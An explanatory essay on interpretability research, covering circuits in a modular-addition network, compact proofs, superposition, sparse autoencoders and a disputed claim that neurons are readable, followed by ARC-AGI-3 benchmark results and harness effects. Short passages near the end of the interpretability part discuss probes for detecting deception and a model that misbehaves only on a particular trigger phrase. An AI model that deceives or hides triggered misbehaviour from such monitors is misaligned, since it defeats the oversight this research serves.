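Such tests can still leave more than one explanation, as Méloux and colleagues found with their second approach, which involved altering neurons. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. Nanda and colleagues partly did this when they removed everything except the five frequencies.

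Studies of language models have produced mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same behaviour in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

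Méloux and colleagues point out that scientists sometimes accept rival explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Anyone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use whichever explanation works. But the comparison holds only if the explanations agree about every case that matters. Two circuits that match on the tested inputs may differ on a new input, and an auditor would then need to know which circuit the network uses.

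### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes grading explanations by using them to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. This doesn't require first deciding which explanation is the true one. Running the network on every input proves the bound without any understanding of the network, and for the 12,769 sums modulo 113 that takes a moment. When there are too many inputs to check, an explanation can shorten the proof by showing that one check covers many cases. A better explanation should therefore allow a proof of a higher b with fewer arithmetic operations, which is how the paper measures a proof's length.

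They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number that gets the most attention.

Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. A second proof relied on the network consisting of separate paths and on the order of the four numbers hardly mattering, which reduced the inputs to check to those with at most three different numbers. This proof took about 34 million operations, four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. A third proof used the whole explanation and took about 2 million operations, but guaranteed only 70.2%.

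The third guarantee is weaker because the explanation describes the network only approximately. Among proofs of equal length, Gross and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity.

Proofs can also help compare rival explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the trigonometric method to other operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list, but in 2024 researchers found a different mechanism in similar networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of such networks, from Wu and colleagues, gave a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length. Yip and colleagues have applied this proof-based approach to modular addition, explaining the middle layer as a form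 of numerical integration.

This standard is much stricter than the usual tests. When researchers remove the parts of a network that they cannot explain, they only need to find that performance holds up. A proof has to assume that those parts do as much damage as they possibly could. In a network with many layers, the assumed damage multiplies. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, and the layer can magnify a difference by at most K, then

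εₗ ≤ K εₗ₋₁ + (new error from layer l)

With K = 2, an error at the start could grow a billionfold over 30 layers. Errors in a real network may mostly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their one-layer networks. When they approximated four sets of weights separately and assumed the worst combination, the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about typical behaviour.

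Labour is another obstacle, because researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to generate such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features. Its main test was on a model that writes simple stories and has 33 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The resulting guarantees were somewhat informative for individual layers of a certain type but still vacuous for the whole model.

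### Why this network could be explained

The adding network is a counterexample to the strongest form of the separate-category view, that people cannot translate what a learned model does into their own terms. It also weakens Petricek's claim about explaining single weights, because we can now explain what the last weights in this network do, and why they follow a cosine pattern, without knowing how training went. We still need the training history to explain why the network uses frequency 14 rather than, say, 15.

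Like other scientific explanations, this one makes predictions and can be challenged with new evidence. It correctly implied that removing one of the five frequencies would hurt the network's performance and that removing other frequencies would not. The Pizza account also identified which sums would be hard for a network. Researchers have challenged the second step of the explanation with new measurements.

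The analysis was much easier because mathematicians already understood the task. They have long used cosines and sines to describe anything that repeats in a cycle, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise the waves in the weights. Every sum also has an indisputable right answer, and the network only does sums. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. Researchers have no known formula to look for when a model recognises a dog or continues a conversation, and a large model does many such things with the same weights. People who hold the young-science view can fairly count this network as a success, but it is weak evidence that anyone will explain a language model equally well.

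## The cat-and-car neuron: how much of a large model can be read

Researchers studying larger networks have no formula like the adding network's to look for, so they have often started by asking what makes individual neurons respond. Many of them concluded that this approach would have limited success after seeing neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a Google image network from 2014. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a clear case of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In October 2026 Cammarata wrote that they had misread it.

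The dispute that followed is partly about neurons and partly about what it means to read a model. Reading can mean naming a part by saying what it responds to or what it does. Even an accurate label for 4e:55 does only this. Reading can also mean explaining a behaviour by showing how parts work together to produce it, or ruling a behaviour out, which requires a guarantee that it will not occur.

### More features than neurons

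Many researchers explained neurons like 4e:55 by superposition. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions (the separate numbers available to hold them). A layer of 1,000 neurons with one neuron per concept could represent at most 1,000 concepts, but a network that handles ordinary photographs or text needs far more.

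*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose that each concept has its own pair of values for neurons A and B, and that the pairs lie evenly spaced around a circle:

- dog: (1, 0)
- apple: (0.31, 0.95)
- heart: (−0.81, 0.59)
- house: (−0.81, −0.59)
- boat: (0.31, −0.95)

The next layer tests for a concept by multiplying the current values of A and B by that concept's pair and adding the two products. If the picture shows only a dog, "dog" scores 1, "apple" and "boat" score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81. If the next layer ignores any score up to 0.31, it detects only the dog. But if a dog and a heart appear together, their values add up to (0.19, 0.59). "Dog" and "heart" then score 0.19 each and "apple" scores 0.62, so the network wrongly detects an apple.

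A network can tolerate such mistakes if the concepts seldom occur together. But anyone who looked only at neuron A would find that it responds strongly to dogs and weakly to apples and boats. The positions of these concepts on the circle are arbitrary, and another arrangement would have worked equally well. If real neurons mix concepts in this way, there is no point in asking what cats and cars have in common.

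Superposition can exist even where single neurons are easy to read. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, but it passes only 1,600 numbers from one layer to the next. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, each layer would add 6,400 meanings to those 1,600 numbers. Finding that neurons are readable would therefore remove one reason to believe in superposition, but it wouldn't rule it out. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and features in superposition in real language models.

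### Sparse autoencoders

If a network mixes its features, researchers need some way to separate them. The usual tool since 2023 has been a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's internal activity. Write x for the values of all the neurons in a layer. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Vf + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce

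‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σfᵢ

The list f is much longer than x, and each entry stands for one possible feature. The first term of the loss rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing the original activity. The second term penalises it for using many features at once, so most entries of f are zero for any given input. Given enough pairs of values from neurons A and B, an autoencoder should find the five directions on the circle. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

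In 2023 Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found a feature that seemed to represent God. A year later they found millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized model. When they amplified one that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes. But according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged at the time that mapping features didn't explain all the model's calculations or show that the model was any safer.

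Enthusiasm then faded. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a sequel to the earlier introduction, recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different features. Many features also turned out to be vaguer than their names. The one for God might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on Stanford's website, adds that autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for such methods.

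An autoencoder also loses information. When researchers replace the activity at one point in a language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions get worse. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq uses the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate that they usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers usually report the damage as a small rise in the loss. He thinks this understates it, because the last small reductions in loss take the most computing power to achieve. An explanation built on the autoencoder's features may therefore leave out whatever separates a good model from a much worse one.

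### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a way to trace how individual features connect. They trained a set of sparse features to stand in for the neurons of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and ran this replacement on one prompt at a time. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. These contributions form an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

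TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes their best-known example, a rhyming couplet. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for rhyming words such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

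A graph of this kind is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the researchers, says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that they test it by turning off parts of the model, as Nanda and colleagues did with the adding network. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

This explains a behaviour, since it shows why the line took the form it did and what would have happened otherwise. But each graph covers a single prompt, and Anthropic's researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That share depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. Even the successful graphs show only a small part of what the model was doing.

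The autoencoder-like stand-in may also be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features from sparse autoencoders, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. Their work preceded Cammarata's essay and was independent of it, so it usefully supports part of what he says.

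### A V shape

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known evidence for superposition was a mistake, and that people can study a network's neurons directly without first training a second model to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis. He published the essay on 15 October 2026 on the website of Goodfire, the startup where he now works, which studies and sells interpretability.

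He reinterprets 4e:55 as responding to a V shape found in both cat faces and the fronts of cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the network. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face does not activate it.

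The V shape is a better description than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table. But it may be incomplete. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. A full account would then have to include how much of the response comes from the shape and how much from the animal or the car.

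Cammarata similarly corrects the interpretation of a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

He proposes "recursive generalisation" instead of superposition: a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed two unrelated things.

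A common theme is easy to find after the fact, as Méloux and colleagues' thousands of explanations for one XOR network suggest. Almost any two things share something, and a researcher who expects a link will keep looking until one turns up. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata on a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to scrambled-looking strings in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found words containing "pr". The discovery is convincing because he could check it, but looser themes are harder to check. For example, he describes another neuron as tracking righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than an expensive one.

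The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made some ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. They did not mix more unrelated concepts, as they should have if networks mix concepts because they run out of neurons. Cammarata then followed the least readable neurons during training and saw them spread to related concepts, which is better evidence for recursive generalisation than finding a common theme afterwards.

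*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's researchers changed a language model's architecture to make its neurons more readable. They succeeded, but warned that the change might have made other features harder to find. A count of readable neurons would not show whether this had happened.

### From 2% to 90%

The figures that drew most attention concern language models. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. His team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

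The 2023 figure came from a strict test of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4, a much larger model, wrote a short explanation of each neuron from examples of the text that activated it. The researchers then scored each explanation by how well someone given only the explanation could predict the neuron's activity. The LessWrong post on superposition reports that the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. A neuron whose strongest responses had an obvious theme could still fail because the explanation missed its weaker ones.

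In modern language models, a neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction counts as a separate pole. For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team asked whether each pole had one main job. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative can therefore count as two clean poles. The result also depends on how many weak responses the team includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could be judged as one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that this is a matter of judgement. He calls the audit preliminary and would have left the number out, but early readers wanted a rough figure.

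Hindustan Times reports that he also went back to GPT-2 XL, examined a random sample of 500 of its neurons with current AI tools, and found one main meaning in about 70% of them. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% must come from the tools and the test. Sampling error could shift the figure by only about four percentage points, so it matters much less than the choice of what to count as one meaning.

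The SoLU experiment shows how much the test can affect the result. Anthropic's researchers asked whether a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for what activates a neuron. Before they changed the architecture, 35% of neurons passed, and afterwards 60% did. These were different networks from GPT-2 XL, but the researchers got 35% without any of today's tools. So thezvi is right that the change from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. A fair comparison would require writing new explanations for GPT-2 XL's neurons and scoring them by the 2023 method.

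### "Little more than a hunch"

Several people at OpenAI called the essay historic, while interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's standard for a neuron with one meaning was too loose, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier.

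They were responding to an essay that promised its technical evidence for later. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata among its authors. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the essay's audit, so it does not directly confirm the 90% figure. But it replaces a judgement about how many meanings a neuron has with tests of what researchers can do with a description of it.

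AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues then gave the description to another model, which had to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague label such as "sport" might be enough to pick out a passage about a particular tennis tournament. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted values that a model predicted from the description. For strong responses, this undid 73% of the damage that substitution could repair. They also used descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised old examples.

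The paper answers much of Potts's complaint for strong responses, but less of it for weak ones. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. On a loss of 2, though, that is a rise of about 0.06, roughly the gap that the original Chinchilla formula predicts between Chinchilla and a model like Gopher. By Bushnaq's reasoning, a small rise in loss can represent a lot of lost ability. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that on rare occasions responds to tornadoes.

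Research at Anthropic, where the feature-based approach had its greatest successes, has since given Cammarata some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely answer. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They do not make the stronger claim that neurons rarely play different roles on different occasions.

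A strong separate-category view would lead one to expect a large network's parts to be meaningless to people, and together these results make that hard to maintain. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion, but Arora and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap reached compatible conclusions elsewhere.

### Neurons in combination

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right, because what a network does depends on which neurons are active together. In a deliberately silly example, he told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

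Shone and Dunlap's work on facts shows the difficulty in an ordinary case. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread out but still readable. This helps explain how the model recalls a particular fact, but it doesn't help much with listing everything the model might do with its neurons.

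Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to explain networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can name, while Hilton means how the whole model works. Nobody has an agreed unit for measuring that, so his number is best taken as an expert's judgement of how much is left to do.

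The gap is clearest when an auditor wants to rule out a behaviour. In the GPT-2 XL sample, about 30% of neurons had no single main meaning, or about 92,000 neurons in the whole model if the same share holds. The auditor would have to show that neither these neurons nor the rare roles of the others contribute to the behaviour, and that no combination of well-labelled neurons produces it. Gross and colleagues had trouble with unexplained parts even in one-layer networks, and neither the essay nor the companion paper reduces that problem for a large model. The tests on individual neurons establish what parts do, and Anthropic's graphs explain behaviour on particular prompts.

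### How much needs to be read

Researchers disagree about whether they should try to understand a whole model. Those in favour point to what complete understanding would let developers do. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, the Hyperdimensional post on the growing metaphor, imagines them turning off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive, and monitoring it in use with something like a near-perfect brain scan.

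Cammarata thinks understanding everything may even be easier than understanding one dangerous part. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each answer in a crossword supplies letters for the others. Larger models have more neurons to explain, but he finds each one has a narrower function that is easier to recognise. He also expects a word like "deception" to cover several mechanisms that matter in different ways, so researchers who look for deception directly may miss the differences. He suggests that trying to understand everything could be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this claim highly speculative.

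Others have doubted that complete understanding is possible. Olah once wrote that a large part of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In a 2024 talk quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that for fundamental reasons he did not think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they could get some interesting clues. He hoped to build systems that reach answers through interpretable steps. The recent work on neurons makes it more plausible that people can understand parts of a network, but it does little to answer Bengio's doubt that they can understand all of it.

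After autoencoders disappointed them, many researchers settled for tools that do a particular job. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind openly made this change in 2025 and began judging its methods by whether they helped with concrete tasks. A linear probe is the simplest of these tools. In an example from the second of the two introductions, researchers average a three-neuron network's activity over many texts about cats and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text, they multiply each neuron's activity by the matching number and add the results. Activity of (1, 0, 0.5) scores about 0.98, which suggests the text is about cats, and (0, 1, 0.1) scores about 0.04. A developer could build a similar probe for deception and run it on every answer a model gives, without knowing what any single neuron does.

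In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more generally against working upwards from neurons. They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. People who study other complex systems work with large-scale properties, as meteorologists do when they predict a storm from pressure and temperature without following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted AI researchers to work from the top down too, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that go with qualities such as honesty, and then learning to monitor and change them. In learning mechanics, Simon and colleagues similarly hope to understand training from the top down.

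The comparison with weather works well for typical behaviour. A meteorologist can ignore individual molecules because no single molecule can cause a storm. But a language model may behave well on nearly every input and badly on one that contains a particular phrase, and a pattern averaged over many texts could miss the few neurons responsible. Someone who works upwards from the neurons might find them without knowing the phrase. The top-down view does, however, fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that even a single fact usually involves many neurons.

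For now, developers can use only partial tools, and the main weakness of these tools is that they depend on examples. Developers train a probe for deception on cases that people have already recognised, so it can miss a kind that nobody has seen. A complete map of the model would not have this weakness if it covered combinations of neurons as well as individual ones.

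## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: do high scores show intelligence?

Nobody can yet fully understand a language model by inspecting its internals, so people judge these models mainly by benchmark scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games meant to test intelligence rather than knowledge. The best model had scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its caution was reasonable, because a high score is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

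### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who designed the test and co-founded the foundation, set out the idea behind it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

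intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew before it began learning the task, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is higher when practice gives less guidance about the situations in the test. If two people with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, at least for that kind of task. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that meet certain conditions. Nobody can compute such lengths in general, so the formula can be used to guide the design of tests but not to score them.

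Chollet's definition of intelligence is one of many. Nguyen mentions a collection of more than 70 and doubts that anyone will find a universal one. He treats intelligence as a mixture of features that can vary separately, such as planning, reasoning and efficiency. This helps explain why some researchers called GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI, while LeCun has said current systems are not even as smart as a cat.

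In Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The tasks require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Everyone should therefore start with similar priors and little relevant experience, so a better score should mean more efficient learning. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder tasks of the same kind. They take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

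### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker also has to work out what the task is. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, click on squares and sometimes undo a move, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy so that the player can discover the basic rules.

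The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If h is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and a is the model's number, the model gets

level score = (h/a)²

with a limited bonus for beating the human figure. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1%. Thinking between moves costs nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

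A model that finished only the first level of every game, with four times as many actions as people, would score 1/15 × 1/16, or about 0.4%. A score of 0.5% therefore does not mean that a model solved one game in 200. Scores this low also depend on which human baseline is used. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, against a baseline set by the second-best of ten players. After the foundation revised its scoring in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

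The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects how the foundation chose them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed. Each game was therefore solved by at least two untrained people on their first attempt, but a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

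### Two scores on the same day

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

OpenAI's researchers wondered why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the harness, the software that shows the model each new grid and carries out its chosen action. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When this record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When the researchers kept the reasoning and had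 the model summarise old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In his response, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. The foundation had planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard but now reports two kinds of result. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long histories.

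ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for Astra on games that the foundation keeps private:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a popular comparison, which TNW had made itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

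The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that harness's conditions. But the adapter score is fairer for comparing models with people, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier reasoning. Someone who forgot it after every move would probably play badly too, and nobody would take that as a sign of low intelligence.

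ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. It concluded that Astra represents meaningful progress towards generalisation, but declined to call the model an AGI because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most problems in the world. Before Astra's success, one of the game developers had said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score would not mean AGI.

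OpenAI emphasized the higher score. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, on Astra "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". OpenAI added that the model had reached the test's ceiling. Both statements are fair if readers take them as claims about the benchmark.

Other companies soon caught up, and eight months after its release, ARC-AGI-3 could barely distinguish the best models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table does not specify the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter result.

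### From a score to an ability

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. People also learn most subjects in order, so someone who can prove new theorems can almost certainly say which of two decimals is larger. An examiner can therefore test a hard skill and assume the easier ones. Engineers similarly reason that a bridge that has just carried forty tonnes should carry ten.

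Models often break this pattern. Nguyen uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that can solve research-level mathematics problems and still make elementary mistakes, such as answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Developers tend to fix famous mistakes like this one, so such examples go out of date quickly, but ARC Prize's table contains newer evidence of unevenness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were close on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%. But on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling only 2.55%. A difference in harness may explain part of the gap. Even so, nobody could have predicted either model's ARC-AGI-3 score from its first two scores.

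Every model in the table that scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 also scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so a high ARC-AGI-3 score is better evidence of a high ARC-AGI-2 score than the reverse. Scores are therefore informative about related abilities, but researchers have to measure which abilities go together in models and cannot assume that the pattern is the same as in people.

This unevenness gives some support to the separate-category view, because an engineer who cannot infer success on easy cases from success on hard ones needs different tests. But ordinary software has the same problem. A program may process a million complicated files and then crash on an empty one, although programmers can look for the cause in readable code.

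Training aimed at a test weakens the inference further. A vocabulary score is good evidence of how many words someone knows, unless that person has studied the words on the test. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the first two ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, few of the test's puzzles are truly new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a task. ARC tasks use these numbers for colors, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC data, but does not show how much of its score came from that training.

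The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, so Astra cannot have got 99.9% just by memorising public games. But developers have known the format since a preview in July 2025, and could have trained their models on exploration and rule-finding in similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an independent check on Claude Opus 5, using a private set of puzzle games called Witness. On Witness, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well when a game used common rules, once stating them before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks these results fit training on that genre of game. The check cannot show what data Anthropic used, and it did not include Astra.

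Chollet's formula includes all relevant experience, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score is based only on actions within the game. A person who has played thousands of puzzle games will probably need fewer moves in a new one than an equally intelligent person who has played none. Astra can learn these games in few moves, but whether it is efficient in Chollet's full sense depends on how much of its training resembled them, which the score does not measure.

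The comparison also depends on which resource is measured. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game.

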